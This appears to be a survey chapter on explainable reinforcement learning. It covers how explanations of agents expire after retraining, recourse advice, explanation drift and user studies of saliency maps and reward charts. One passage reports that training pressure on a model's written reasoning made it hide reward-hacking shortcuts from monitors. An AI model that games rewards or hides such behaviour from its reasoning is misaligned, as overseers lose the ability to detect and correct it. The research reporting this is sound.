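Suppose a mechanic fits the delivery robot with new tyres. Their better grip lets it brake in time at the lowered barrier, which changes the true damage term of the short route from −4.0 to −0.5. Everything else stays the same.

| | Delivery | Delay | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 8.0 | −2.5 | −0.2 | 5.3 |
| Short route, as the robot estimates it | 9.0 | −1.0 | −4.0 | 4.0 |
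| Short route, with the new tyres | 9.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 7.5 |

The robot has no input that describes its tyres, so it keeps taking the long route, and its chart still shows avoided damage as the reason. That reason matches the robot's estimates but is false of the world, because the detour now avoids only 0.3 of damage and loses 2.5 in delivery and delay. A dispatcher can still learn from the chart why the robot makes the detour, but would be wrong to conclude from it that the short route is dangerous.

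The explanation lasts until the robot has learned enough about its new tyres. With a learning rate of 0.1, each trip on the short route closes a tenth of the gap between the estimated damage and the true value. If every trip turns out exactly average, the estimate after $n$ trips is

$$-0.5-3.5\times0.9^{\,n}.$$

| Trips on the short route since the change | Estimated damage | Total for the short route | Preferred route |
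|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 4.0 | Long |
| 2 | −3.3 | 4.7 | Long |
| 4 | −2.8 | 5.2 | Long |
| 5 | −2.6 | 5.4 | Short |
| Very many | −0.5 | 7.5 | Short |

During the first four trips, the stated reason for preferring the long route remains "to avoid damage", although that route's lead shrinks from 1.3 to 0.1. A dispatcher who sees only the reason gets no warning that the preference is about to change. After the fifth trip, the agent prefers the short route. Once the estimates have settled, the chart shows the short route ahead on delivery and delay and only slightly behind on damage.

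The robot may take a long time to make those five trips, because it avoids the short route when the barrier is down. If it explores by taking that route on one in ten of those visits, it needs 50 visits on average. If it never explores, its estimate stays at −4.0 indefinitely, and the explanation remains true of the robot even though the estimate is wrong.

Different explanations of this robot expire at different times. The rule about barrier and battery describes only which action the robot takes, so it holds until the robot's preference changes. The same is true of a surrogate that copies that preference. A forecast of collisions fails as soon as the tyres are changed. Ruggeri and colleagues, for example, compute their forecasts for a given policy from experience of what follows each action. Experience gathered before the tyre change would make the short route look too dangerous, even if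 the policy stayed the same.

After retraining, the old rule may be wrong about most visits with the barrier down. If the preference reverses at every battery level above 20%, all three leaves of the robot's tree give the short route, so the tree shrinks to a single instruction. The old answer to the dispatcher's question, "How can I get it to take the short route?", was to raise the barrier, which is now unnecessary.

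### What stays current in each kind of agent

A readable policy is its own explanation, so the version currently running always describes the agent accurately. But people work from printouts and memory, which can be out of date. Suppose retraining moves the robot's battery threshold from 20% to 25%. A dispatcher who learned the old rule will mispredict the robot whenever the barrier is down and the charge is between 20% and 25%. This may happen so rarely that weeks pass before anyone notices.

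Readable rules still have an advantage after an update, because anyone can compare two short rules and see which number changed. Two versions of a neural network may differ in every weight, and the differences would mean nothing to a reader. But the advantage holds only when the rules people read are the ones that control the robot. If an operator keeps one of Silva and colleagues' soft trees in control and lets it keep learning, the simplified tree that people read is a copy, and it goes out of date as a surrogate would.

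Many built-in explanations come from the same computation as the decision. Bekkemoen notes that agents with attention produce their maps during the forward pass, the calculation that turns an observation into an action. Each map therefore belongs to the version of the agent that acted, and so does a chart of separate Q-values. Such a chart can still be wrong about the world, as in the tyre example. Its forecasts also assume that the agent will behave a certain way after the next action, so when training changes that behaviour, the agent needs new experience before the forecasts are right again.

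A separately trained explainer can become even more outdated. If developers retrained the driving policy of Kim and colleagues but left the other networks alone, those networks would receive internal signals whose meaning had changed. They would still produce a sentence for every manoeuvre, and a passenger could not tell that they had been trained on the old policy's signals.

Post hoc explanations, including surrogates, highlight clips, behaviour graphs and answers from a log, describe the version of the agent they came from. An explanation based on last year's log may already be out of date when it appears. Methods that query the agent directly, such as blurring part of a screen or the search by Elashkin and Grumberg, give a current answer each time someone runs them, but a saved answer still describes only the version queried.

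The three kinds therefore differ more in who has to act when an explanation expires than in whether it expires. The reader has to look at a readable policy again, the developer has to make sure that every part behind a built-in explanation is up to date, and an analyst has to redo at least some of the work behind a post hoc explanation.

### A robot that announces its plans while it learns

In *Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Fukuchi, Yamakawa and colleagues raised this problem early. They criticised Hayes and Shah's query-template program because it models the robot's behaviour and then assumes that the policy will not change. That assumption fails when a robot keeps learning while it works with people.

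Their own method reuses an expert's instructions as announcements. To find out what the agent is about to do, a program asks the current policy for an action, predicts the next state, and repeats this $n$ times. The planned movement is the difference between the predicted state and the present one:

$$\Delta s_t=s_{t+n}-s_t.$$

The program then describes the movement in words. It groups the movements from the agent's highest-scoring past episodes and averages the instructions that the expert gave during the movements in each group. It describes a new movement using the average instruction for its group.

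Only the simulation reflects changes in the policy. The groups and their meanings come from earlier episodes, when the agent may have moved differently. If the agent later learns a new manoeuvre, the program has to assign it to one of the old groups, even if that group's meaning doesn't fit.

A small experiment by Fukuchi and colleagues shows how a poor set of groups can mislead people. It used a version of lunar lander in which the landing site could be on the left, in the centre or on the right. The expert's instructions were to fall left, straight down or right, and the program sorted the movements into eight groups. Nine students, five of whom also saw the announcements, watched the first 20 frames of a landing and predicted where the craft would come down. Across 20 landings, the two sets of students differed significantly in only two.

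In one of these, the craft fell in a straight line and then veered far to the right. The announcements pointed to the right, and the students who saw them predicted better. In the other, the craft drifted gently to the left, but the announcements suggested a nearly straight fall, and the students who saw them predicted worse. The groups described rightward movements in more detail than leftward ones, so none of them matched a slight leftward drift well. An update that gave the agent unfamiliar movements could cause similar errors, though no update caused this one.

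The experiment also favoured the simulation, because the program predicted future states with the game's own engine. A delivery robot would have to use an imperfect predictor. If that predictor was still based on the old tyres, the robot could announce the wrong movement even with an up-to-date policy.

Fukuchi and colleagues presented the method as suitable for agents whose policy changes, but they had not tested the old announcements on an agent after training it further. In a follow-up, *Application of Instruction-Based Behavior Explanation to a Reinforcement Learning Agent with Changing Policy* (2017), Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had verified this use. They revised the method, built an explanation model for an immature agent, and found that the model remained applicable after the agent had trained further. According to Bekkemoen, the original version will not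 work once the policy's parameters change. He reports that the revision replaced the grouping with a model that learns, through supervised learning, to translate states into explanations.

The follow-up suggests that developers don't have to rebuild an explainer after every round of training. How long an explainer stays accurate depends on how far the agent's behaviour moves from the examples it learned from.

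### When training changes the explanation itself

In the cases so far, the explanation goes out of date because the agent or the world changes. Training can also change the explanation without changing the behaviour it should reveal.

Many language models, for example, write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read this text to find out why a model did something. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, so a model can learn reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended. A coding model might make a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

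Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. Google analysed it to estimate the effect of putting training pressure directly on a model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

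An overseer who only counted the admissions would have thought the model was improving. Reading the reasoning revealed about 89% of the shortcuts at the start of training and about 64% at the end. If the overseer needs to catch at least 80%, this way of monitoring stopped being good enough at some point during training.

An example shows how pressure on the reasoning could have this effect. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of $g$, and the model loses $p$ if its reasoning mentions the shortcut. Taking the shortcut then earns $g-p$ if the model mentions it and $g$ if it doesn't. Training therefore favours leaving the shortcut out of the reasoning, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive.

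Google also looked at a comparable run after it hid the model's thoughts, which removed the direct pressure on them, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it more likely that pressure on the reasoning, rather than further training alone, caused the decline. The figures come from one small run, so they are evidence that the link can weaken, but not an estimate of how quickly it weakens in other models.

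Training on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning misleading, because the model can often leave out a sentence and still act in the same way. The delivery robot's separate Q-values are harder to detach from its behaviour, since their sum determines the route, but training on them can make them misleading too. Suppose someone finds the charts alarming and penalises the robot for large damage bars. The network could then record the short route's expected loss as −1.0 for damage and −4.0 for delay, where it used to have −4.0 and −1.0. The total would be unchanged and the robot would still take the long route, but the dispatcher would conclude that it did so to save time.

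## Detecting and replacing outdated explanations

Suppose the delivery robot chooses between two routes, and a surrogate matches its choice in 96 of 100 logged states. After the developers retrain the robot, it picks the other route in 12 of those states. If the surrogate was right in all 12 before the retraining, it now matches the robot in 84 states. In the best case, the 12 include all four states where the surrogate was wrong. The surrogate is now right in those four and wrong in the other eight, so it matches the robot in 92 states.

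An owner who requires at least 90 cannot tell from these figures whether the surrogate still passes. It passes only if the update changed at least three of the four states it used to get wrong. If the 12 changes fell at random, the chance of that would be about 0.5%. But developers often retrain an agent to correct odd behaviour, and a simple surrogate is most likely to fail where the agent behaves oddly, so the real chance may be much higher. The owner has to compare the surrogate with the new policy to find out. (With six changes or fewer the surrogate would certainly have passed, and with 15 or more it would certainly have failed.)

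A hundred states is also a small sample. If the true agreement is 92%, a sample of that size could easily give anything from 87% to 97%. Estimating the agreement to within one percentage point takes about 2,800 states, and more if many come from the same trip and resemble one another. The states should come from trips made since the update, because the new policy may take the robot to different places.

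### Advice that expires before anyone can act on it

Most measurements of how quickly explanations go out of date concern classifiers that approve or refuse people for things like loans. Researchers call advice on reversing a refusal "algorithmic recourse", and it answers the same kind of "how to" question as advice on getting the robot to take the short route. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* that such advice takes time to follow. An applicant who needs a degree to get a loan may spend years earning one, and by then a degree may no longer be enough.

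They define a temporal invalidation rate for advice $\theta$ after a delay $\tau$:

$$\Delta h(\theta;\tau)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|h^{t+\tau}(\hat x^{t+\tau})-h^{t}(\hat x^{t})\right|\,\right].$$

Here $h^t$ is the classifier's score at time $t$, and $\hat x^t$ describes a person who has followed the advice. A rate of 0.3 means the score has moved by 0.3 on average, up or down. For linear classifiers, they prove that the rate is at most a constant times the sum of the change in the classifier's weights and the change in the person's features. Explanations of agents can likewise become outdated when the policy or the situation changes.

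In their experiments, De Toni and colleagues added artificial trends, such as fluctuating incomes, to existing data and left the classifier unchanged. The table shows how often advice still led to approval in a loan task. The first two methods include a safety margin, so the advice works even if the person's features differ somewhat from the recorded ones. The third forecasts many possible futures and looks for advice that works in the worst of them.

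| Time step | Small margin | Large margin | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86% | 92% | 82% |
| 60 | 39% | 65% | 89% |
| 70 | 42% | 66% | 84% |
| 100 | 7% | 24% | 72% |

The forecasting method depends on a good forecast, and its results varied widely between runs. On data about rearrest, it underestimated the trend, and its advice still worked only 78% of the time at the end, compared with 87% for an ordinary method. On census data, one ordinary method's advice still worked 97% of the time at step 100. Because the researchers chose the trends, we can't use these figures to estimate how fast advice expires in a real bank, let alone for a robot.

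For agents, too, whether a suggested change still works depends on the delay before someone makes it. A robot's situation changes much faster than a loan applicant's, partly through its own actions, but a dispatcher may need only minutes to act. An owner with a simulator can measure the effect of the delay by running the simulator forward for as long as the dispatcher needs, making the suggested change, and checking which action the policy outputs.

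Advice can also expire because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that uses a classifier to select applicants for software jobs. Applicants can improve their scores by earning a master's degree or by being more active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The degree makes them better qualified, but GitHub activity is only a sign of being qualified, and a program can fake it with daily posts. If many applicants do this, GitHub activity no longer predicts skill, and the company's next classifier may reject the people who followed the advice.

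The researchers tested this in five artificial settings and one based on real college admissions data. They retrained each classifier on a mixture in which a third of the data came from people who had followed its advice. In the college setting, acceptance of those people fell by nearly 80% under two common methods, which look for the easiest way to change the prediction. Advice to change only the causes of being qualified kept its acceptance rate in all six settings. The 80% is closer to a worst case than to a typical one, because the researchers had made signs of being qualified easier to change than causes, which steered the common methods towards bad advice.

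Advice about causes can fail too, at least in theory. In an example that König and colleagues constructed, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, compared with only 18% of those who got the degree because of the advice. If a fifth of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice, the next classifier rejects everyone with a degree.

An agent that keeps learning could respond to people in the same way. Suppose that at another junction, a barrier comes down whenever forklifts are crossing. Dispatchers learn that the robot takes the short route if they raise the barrier, so they raise it while forklifts are still crossing. After several collisions, the robot learns to avoid the short route whether the barrier is up or down. Raising the barrier no longer works because the dispatchers did it when the route was unsafe. Advice to hold back the forklifts would have kept working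 for longer.

### Reasons that change while accuracy holds

Research on continual learning, in which a network learns from data that arrive in stages, suggests that explanations need rechecking even when an updated agent performs as well as before. In *A Protocol for Continual Explanation of SHAP*, Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images and spoken commands in five stages, with two new classes in each. They then compared the networks' SHAP values for examples from the first stage with those of a network that had learned everything at once.

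Some of the networks also trained on stored examples from earlier stages, which is called replay. On images, replay kept the explanations closer to the reference. For one class of small photographs, it cut the measured difference to about a seventh. In the speech network, which had a trained memory, replay raised accuracy from about 20% to 80–90% but moved the SHAP values further from the reference. When the researchers left the memory part at its random starting values, accuracy was comparable and the explanations stayed stable.

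This result matters for agents because many have a trained memory and learn from stored experience. But for speech, Cossu and colleagues compared only the total of the positive SHAP values, so they can't tell which sounds gained or lost importance. They also measured distance from a reference network rather than from the same network's earlier explanations.

*Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) describes the same problem in image classifiers. A network may keep its accuracy while it shifts from relying on a bird's beak to relying on the foliage behind the bird. A new saliency map would highlight the foliage, but someone using an old map could not detect the shift from the accuracy.

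One remedy is to save a map with each stored example and penalise the network when its maps change. Elisha and colleagues object that if the network was already relying on foliage when it produced the map, the penalty preserves the mistake. They instead have a language model list visible features of each class, such as a curved beak, and a second program mark those features in the images. Training then rewards the network for relying on the marked regions. On bird photographs, accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 72.2% for a method that saves maps, and the overlap between the explanations and the annotated regions rose from 52.6% to 58.8%. The improvement in overlap is less surprising than the improvement in accuracy, because the training rewards something close to overlap.

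A developer could similarly train the robot to rely on the barrier and not on the warning lamp. But an agent's reasons sometimes ought to change. After the robot gets new tyres, for example, training that preserved its old reasons would keep it taking a detour it no longer needs.

### Repairing an old answer

Adjusting an outdated explanation may take less work than producing a new one. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) try this in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, using counterfactuals for classifiers that learn continuously. They trained a classifier on 1,000 examples, generated counterfactuals with a method designed to withstand changes in the model, and then fed the classifier 2,000 more examples from a gradually changing source. In the hardest of three artificial data streams, 29% of the counterfactuals still worked at the end for one type of classifier and 35%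 for another. In the mildest stream, nearly all still worked.

Their repair method checks each counterfactual $x'$ after every ten new examples. If it no longer gives the wanted result, or gives it with a probability below 0.6, the program moves it a short distance:

$$x'\leftarrow x'+0.05\,\frac{2\hat u+\hat r}{\lVert 2\hat u+\hat r\rVert}.$$

The vector $\hat u$ points towards recent examples with the desired result. The vector $\hat r$ points back towards the original case, which keeps the suggested change small. A second version can also choose $\hat u$ by testing which small changes make the desired result more likely. If the original case now gets the desired result without any changes, the program retires the counterfactual.

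Suppose the robot is at the lowered barrier with its battery at 60%, and the old answer is that it would take the short route at 20%. An update then lowers the threshold to 12%. The program tests the old answer and finds that the robot now takes the long route at 20%, so it lowers the answer to 15% and then to 10%, where the robot takes the short route again. This method works for a quantity like charge, but not for a barrier, which is either up or down and can't be changed in small steps.

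After repair, between 95% and 100% of the counterfactuals worked in every test. Two hundred rounds of repair took 2.4 to 2.8 seconds, while generating new counterfactuals once with the original method took 6.7 to 8.4 seconds. The simplest alternative, which looks up the nearest known example with the wanted result, took only 0.05 seconds for eight rounds, always gave a working answer, and required smaller changes. But its answers were less plausible, since only 41–74% of the recent examples around them had the wanted result, compared with 83–100% for repaired counterfactuals. Repair therefore makes most sense when the original method is slow and the answer has to be realistic. Kostrzewa and colleagues tested only gradual change in artificial data with few features, but a retrained agent may change abruptly.

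### Comparing versions of an agent

Studies of agents have looked less at how quickly explanations expire than at how behaviour changes during training. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022), in *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*, divide the training history into time windows and draw one behaviour graph for each. A program also divides the state space into regions, which serve as the nodes of every graph. It adds regions and windows one at a time to increase

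$$\text{JSD}-\alpha(m-1)-\beta(n-1),$$

where $m$ is the number of regions and $n$ the number of windows. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a single move between regions reveals about which window it came from. It is high when the windows contain clearly different behaviour. The other two terms keep the graphs few and small.

For an agent that learned to cross a maze in 750 episodes, the program produced 12 regions and ten windows. Two of its first three dividing lines matched the maze's walls, which the agent had to learn to get past. The graphs also showed a temporary problem in the sixth window, when the agent often got stuck below the upper wall. As a check, the researchers had a lunar lander act at random for 250 episodes before it started to learn. All the boundaries between its six windows fell in the learning phase, as they should.

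The maze agent's 750 episodes were divided into ten windows, so each graph described the agent for 75 episodes on average. A lower penalty $\beta$ would produce more windows, so 75 episodes is not a natural lifetime for these explanations. Because the graphs record where the agent ends up, they can also reveal a change in the world, such as new tyres, even if the policy stays the same. But the method needs a complete history, and Bewley and colleagues leave a version that runs during training to future work.

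An agent's decisions can settle at very different times during training. Elashkin and Grumberg ran their search on a taxi agent before training, halfway through and at the end. Beside its passenger, the halfway agent already chose "pick up", and the region of similar situations in which it did so was as small as the finished agent's. An explanation of that choice from halfway through training would still have been correct at the end. In another state, the halfway agent wrongly drove north, and any small change in the situation changed its action. The finished agent drove south there and kept doing so under many changes, so the old explanation would have been useless. An owner who replaces all of an agent's explanations on the same schedule will replace some needlessly and others too late.

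To show people where two policies differ, Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, developed a program called DISAGREEMENTS. It lets one agent act in a simulator and asks the other what it would do in each state. When they disagree, the program lets the second agent go its own way for a few steps, records the result, and returns it to the point of disagreement. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed. Each disagreement gets a score,

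$$\left|V(s_{1})-V(s_{2})\right|,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the last states that the two agents reach, and $V$ is the sum of both agents' value estimates after rescaling to the same range. A disagreement that soon stops mattering, such as overtaking a car on the left or on the right, scores low. Viewers see the five most important disagreements, with both agents on the screen.

The researchers compared these clips with separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries of each agent, which can look alike if both agents do the same thing in the most critical moments. People were better at identifying the better agent with DISAGREEMENTS, and its clips conveyed differences in behaviour at least as well as the HIGHLIGHTS summaries did. Amitai and Amir designed DISAGREEMENTS to compare separate agents, but it would also work for two versions of one agent if the owner has kept the old version and has a simulator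 that can return to an earlier state. If the update changed the reward, the two sets of values describe different goals, and putting them on one scale does not make them comparable.

### Four ways of showing an update

Solomon and colleagues tested whether people can tell if an update has helped. Their 280 participants, recruited online, trained an agent on a small board to collect coloured balls, avoid lava and reach a goal. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step.

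After some practice, each participant went through five rounds in which they watched the agent play and corrected the moves they disliked. The program then proposed whichever of six ready-made policies agreed best with the participant's corrections so far, rather than retraining the agent. Participants knew that an update could make the agent worse. They then saw the update in one of four ways.

| Way of showing the update | What participants saw | Participants |
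|---|---|---|
| Notice only | A message that the agent had changed | 69 |
| Same board | Both versions on the board they had just corrected | 62 |
| Random board | Both versions on one of 18 boards, picked at random | 76 |
| Contrasting board | Both versions on a board where their scores differed most | 73 |

Participants who saw both versions chose which one to keep. For those who got only the notice, the program adopted every update. In that group, 65% of the updates improved the average score over the 18 boards, so accepting every update would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

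People who saw the contrasting board were best at choosing the version with the higher average score. Their advantage was largest for harmful updates, where they judged 72.7% correctly. People who saw the same board judged only 42.0% of these correctly and accepted the rest. Seeing the same board was better for the narrower question of whether the agent had improved on that board. When it had, 89.8% of choices were correct, compared with 77.7% for the contrasting board.

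The contrasting board also led to better agents, whose final versions scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for the random board and 8.11 for the notice. At the end, participants could earn a bonus by playing a round themselves or letting the agent play. Those with the contrasting board were the most willing to let the agent play, though only the difference from the random board was statistically significant. Theirs was also the only group in which people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than those who played themselves.

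Satisfaction ratings did not reflect any of this. On a seven-point scale, they averaged 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for the contrasting one and 4.61 for the random one, with no significant differences. People found the same board most helpful for seeing how their corrections had changed the agent, even though it left them poor at spotting harmful updates. A developer who asked users which display they liked could easily choose the wrong one.

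The program could find the contrasting board because it knew the scoring rule, but an owner who knows the rule could tell people both scores. When people's preferences are unknown, a program has to look for differences in behaviour instead, as DISAGREEMENTS does, and the study did not test whether that works equally well. Showing only one board can also mislead people. An update might do slightly worse on 17 boards and much better on the last, and participants would see only the last. The participants were not experts, and the policies were simpler than most that people use at work.

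### Records, rechecks and renewal

Every explanation should carry the version of the policy it describes and the date when someone made it. For a prediction of outcomes, the record also needs the relevant facts about the world, such as which tyres the robot had. Georgiades proposes a way to check whether such records are complete:

$$C=\frac{\text{links found in the record}}{\text{links required}}.$$

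For a trip by the robot, the required links might be the sensor readings, the policy version, the Q-values, the command and what the motors did. If the policy version is missing, $C$ is 0.8, and the operator should mark the record as incomplete. The proposal also requires systems to preserve the evidence immediately after an incident, before later data overwrite it. Nobody has yet tested this design in use. Even a complete record would identify what took part in a decision without proving what caused it.

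After an update, the owner can run the old and new policies on the same states to find the decisions that changed, then test each explanation against the new policy. To test an explanation that gives reasons, the owner also needs an experiment, such as switching off the warning lamp. These tests should be repeated on a schedule between updates, because the world can change even when the policy hasn't been updated. If an explanation fails, its users need the new version and a clear example of how it differs from the old one.

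The old explanation should stay on file for inquiries into past acts. Keeping the old policy is better still, because investigators can use it to answer new questions, whereas a saved explanation answers only the question asked at the time. Few tools help compare versions. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) lists 17 explanation methods for tabular data, and only its own method covers explanations over time and across several models. The method reasons about decision trees, so an analyst could use it to look for a change that works under both the old and new surrogates.

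Instead of renewing an explanation, one can make it robust in advance, but this can reduce its success rate and doesn't guarantee that it will stay valid. In the loan task, the larger margin raised the success rate at step 100 from 7% to 24%, which is still poor. With another method on census data, a larger margin reduced success from 98% to 54% even at the first check. De Toni and colleagues also prove that for any fixed margin, some trend will eventually invalidate the advice.

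Renewal is usually the better choice when an agent's owner can query the agent easily. Rechecking a surrogate on 2,800 states takes little computing, and a dispatcher can get a new answer before the next trip. Renewal is less useful to someone already acting on the old answer. A student two years into a degree gains little from hearing that the bank's requirements have changed, and a new recommendation would also take time to follow. For such advice, a forecast or a wider margin is worth some extra effort, and the person should know how long the advice is likely to hold.

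## What people in different roles need, and how to choose a method

One morning, the delivery robot takes the long route three times. The dispatcher wants to know whether to expect late parcels, the developer suspects a fault, and a worker in the corridor only wants to know which way the robot will turn. A single explanation is unlikely to suit all three. No kind of explainable agent is best in general, so an owner should identify who needs the explanation and what they want to know before choosing a method. The explanation must also be true of the agent, whoever receives it.

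### Needs, roles and knowledge

Bekkemoen lists several reasons why people need explanations at all. The questions about the robot in this table are illustrations.

| Need | What the person wants to do | A question about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Decide whether to leave a decision to the agent | What will it do when the corridor is crowded? |
| Adjustment, including debugging | Find faults and fix them | Why did it turn back in an empty corridor? |
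| New insight | Learn something about the task | Why does it avoid the lift at noon? |
| Fairness | Check that the agent doesn't put some people at a disadvantage | Would the east ward get its parcels sooner if it ordered as much as the west ward? |
| Accountability | Establish who or what is responsible | Why did it hit the barrier? |

Bekkemoen describes trust as a willingness to let the system decide, or as confidence that it will behave as intended. An accurate explanation of a faulty agent should reduce both, so raising trust shouldn't be the goal, and a rise in trust doesn't show that an explanation works.

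Researchers usually group stakeholders, the people who need explanations, by role or by expertise. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes schemes based on role, such as one that separates a model's creators, operators and examiners from the people its decisions affect. Schemes based on expertise place people on a scale from novice to expert, sometimes with a separate category for experts on the data.

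One objection to grouping people by role is that roles mix up what people know with what they need. An auditor may want the same detailed view of a model as its developer without having the developer's training. A doctor and a patient may both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model but need different explanations of its output. People's needs also change as they get used to a system, even if their role stays the same. Grouping people by level of expertise instead tends to leave out what they learn from experience.

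Suresh and colleagues therefore describe people's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (from study), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience), and it can be about machine learning, the domain of the data or the wider setting. The dispatcher has never studied reinforcement learning, uses the dispatch software easily, and remembers that the barrier sticks on cold mornings. An explanation for this person can mention the barrier without introducing it, but should express a difference of 1.3 units of reward in familiar terms, such as minutes or damaged parcels.

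Suresh and colleagues' scheme divides needs into three levels: long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and immediate tasks. The dispatcher's goal might be reliable deliveries, the objective to decide when to overrule the robot, and the task to compare two routes. The researchers applied the scheme to 58 papers and could describe the stakeholders in them consistently. This is evidence that the categories fit the literature, but the researchers have not shown that explanations designed with the scheme work better.

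Telling developers what an explanation is for may not be enough to make them design for its readers. Tjaden (2025), in *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations*, gave 124 students a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in smartphone images and asked them to act as its developers and explain it. Each student received one of six policies. Each policy was either short or long, and it either stated one of two purposes (preserving people's dignity or helping people and AI work together) or stated none.

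The purpose students were given made no measurable difference. Their explanations often ignored stakeholders' priorities, and Tjaden usually could not tell which purpose a student had received. To explain individual predictions, 85% of the students used LIME or a similar tool called Anchor, which highlight the influential regions of an image, but the results often seemed meaningless for their intended readers. Students also tended to claim they had met requirements when they had not. Of those with the short policy, 58% said their explanation served its purpose, compared with 28% of those with the long one, although only the long policy asked for evidence of this.

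The participants were students explaining a classifier, and a researcher judged the explanations without asking patients or doctors. The students may also have chosen tools because they had used them before. Still, the study gives a reason to involve the intended readers directly, because a written policy did not make developers think about them and the developers' own assessments were unreliable.

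### Three levels of evaluation

Bekkemoen uses a scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) that divides evaluations of explanations into three levels. A functionally grounded evaluation measures a property of the explanation, such as its fidelity or length, without human participants. In a human-grounded evaluation, people use the explanation in a simplified task, such as predicting moves in a game. In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real task with the explanation, such as doctors making diagnoses. This last level is the most accurate and the most expensive.

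For the delivery robot, a functionally grounded test compares a surrogate with the policy on logged states. In a human-grounded test, students predict the robot's route in a simulator. In an application-grounded test, dispatchers would receive the explanations during their shifts, and evaluators would count how often the dispatchers wrongly overrule the robot. Each level can reveal problems that the others miss. A surrogate could match the robot almost perfectly and still be too long for a dispatcher to read, while an explanation that students find clear could cite the warning lamp that the robot ignores.

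Tests with people are uncommon at either level. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Milani and colleagues in which only 16 of 74 papers on explaining agents included a user study. The studies below are all human-grounded. Their participants are students or online workers, and their agents play games or drive on a simulated highway. These studies can show that one explanation makes a task easier than another does, but a hospital or warehouse would still have to run its own tests.

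### Saliency maps and reward charts in use

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested saliency maps and decomposed rewards on 124 people who had never taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack an object in one of four quadrants of the map. Participants predicted the attack, then saw what the agent did, along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

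Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither. The two explanations also seemed to help people notice different things. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent predicted penalties for attacking its friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. This prediction was left over from training, when the agent sometimes attacked friends at random. Fifteen participants noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen saliency maps. This is weaker evidence, since about half of all participants saw maps.

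Prediction accuracy, however, depended heavily on the situation and did not improve with practice. At one decision point, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and everyone who had only the reward bars guessed wrong. The researchers think these people needed the maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered. At three other points, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best.

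Some people who were given both explanations tried to take everything into account. Their group took more extra time than the two single-explanation groups combined, and ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. More information helped people describe the agent but sometimes made it harder to predict its next move. An owner has to decide whether description or prediction matters more.

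Reward charts should work best for people who want to know an agent's priorities. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this with 127 people on a driving task and 159 on Pac-Man. Participants saw moments of the agent's behavior, chosen either at random or by the HIGHLIGHTS program, with or without reward charts. They judged which reward the agent valued more in pairs such as one for speed and one for driving in the right-hand lane.

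Charts improved people's answers in both tasks. Choosing moments with HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and combining it with charts was not significantly better than charts alone. The combination may help when an agent's priorities are close. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people were right 55% of the time with charts and highlights, 44% with charts of random moments, 26% with highlight clips alone and 18% with random clips. These differences come from one agent, and the uncertainty ranges are wide.

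Two features of the study favoured the charts. People with charts saw still images while the others saw short videos, so the groups differed in more than the charts. Septon and colleagues also concede that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well, because a chart of what an agent values comes close to stating the correct answer. This close fit between explanation and question makes the study unfair as a general comparison of methods, but an owner should look for such a fit when choosing one.

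Saliency maps did less well in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, where Huber, Weitz and colleagues showed 133 online workers clips of three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. Participants described each agent's strategy in writing, selected the objects that mattered most to it, and chose which of two agents should play for them. People who saw important moments were better at selecting the objects than people who saw random ones. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to any of the tasks, although there was a trend towards better descriptions.

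When participants gave reasons for their answers, most did not mention the maps. One did not know whether to prefer an agent that looked around the board or one that concentrated on a small area. Huber and colleagues point out that maps are easier to interpret for image classifiers, where a viewer only has to see which object led to the label. With an agent, the viewer also has to work out how a highlighted object affects the agent's long-term behaviour. An earlier study, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), found that maps of important objects were no more helpful than plain screenshots for predicting an agent's behaviour, though the results varied a lot between trials.

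### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

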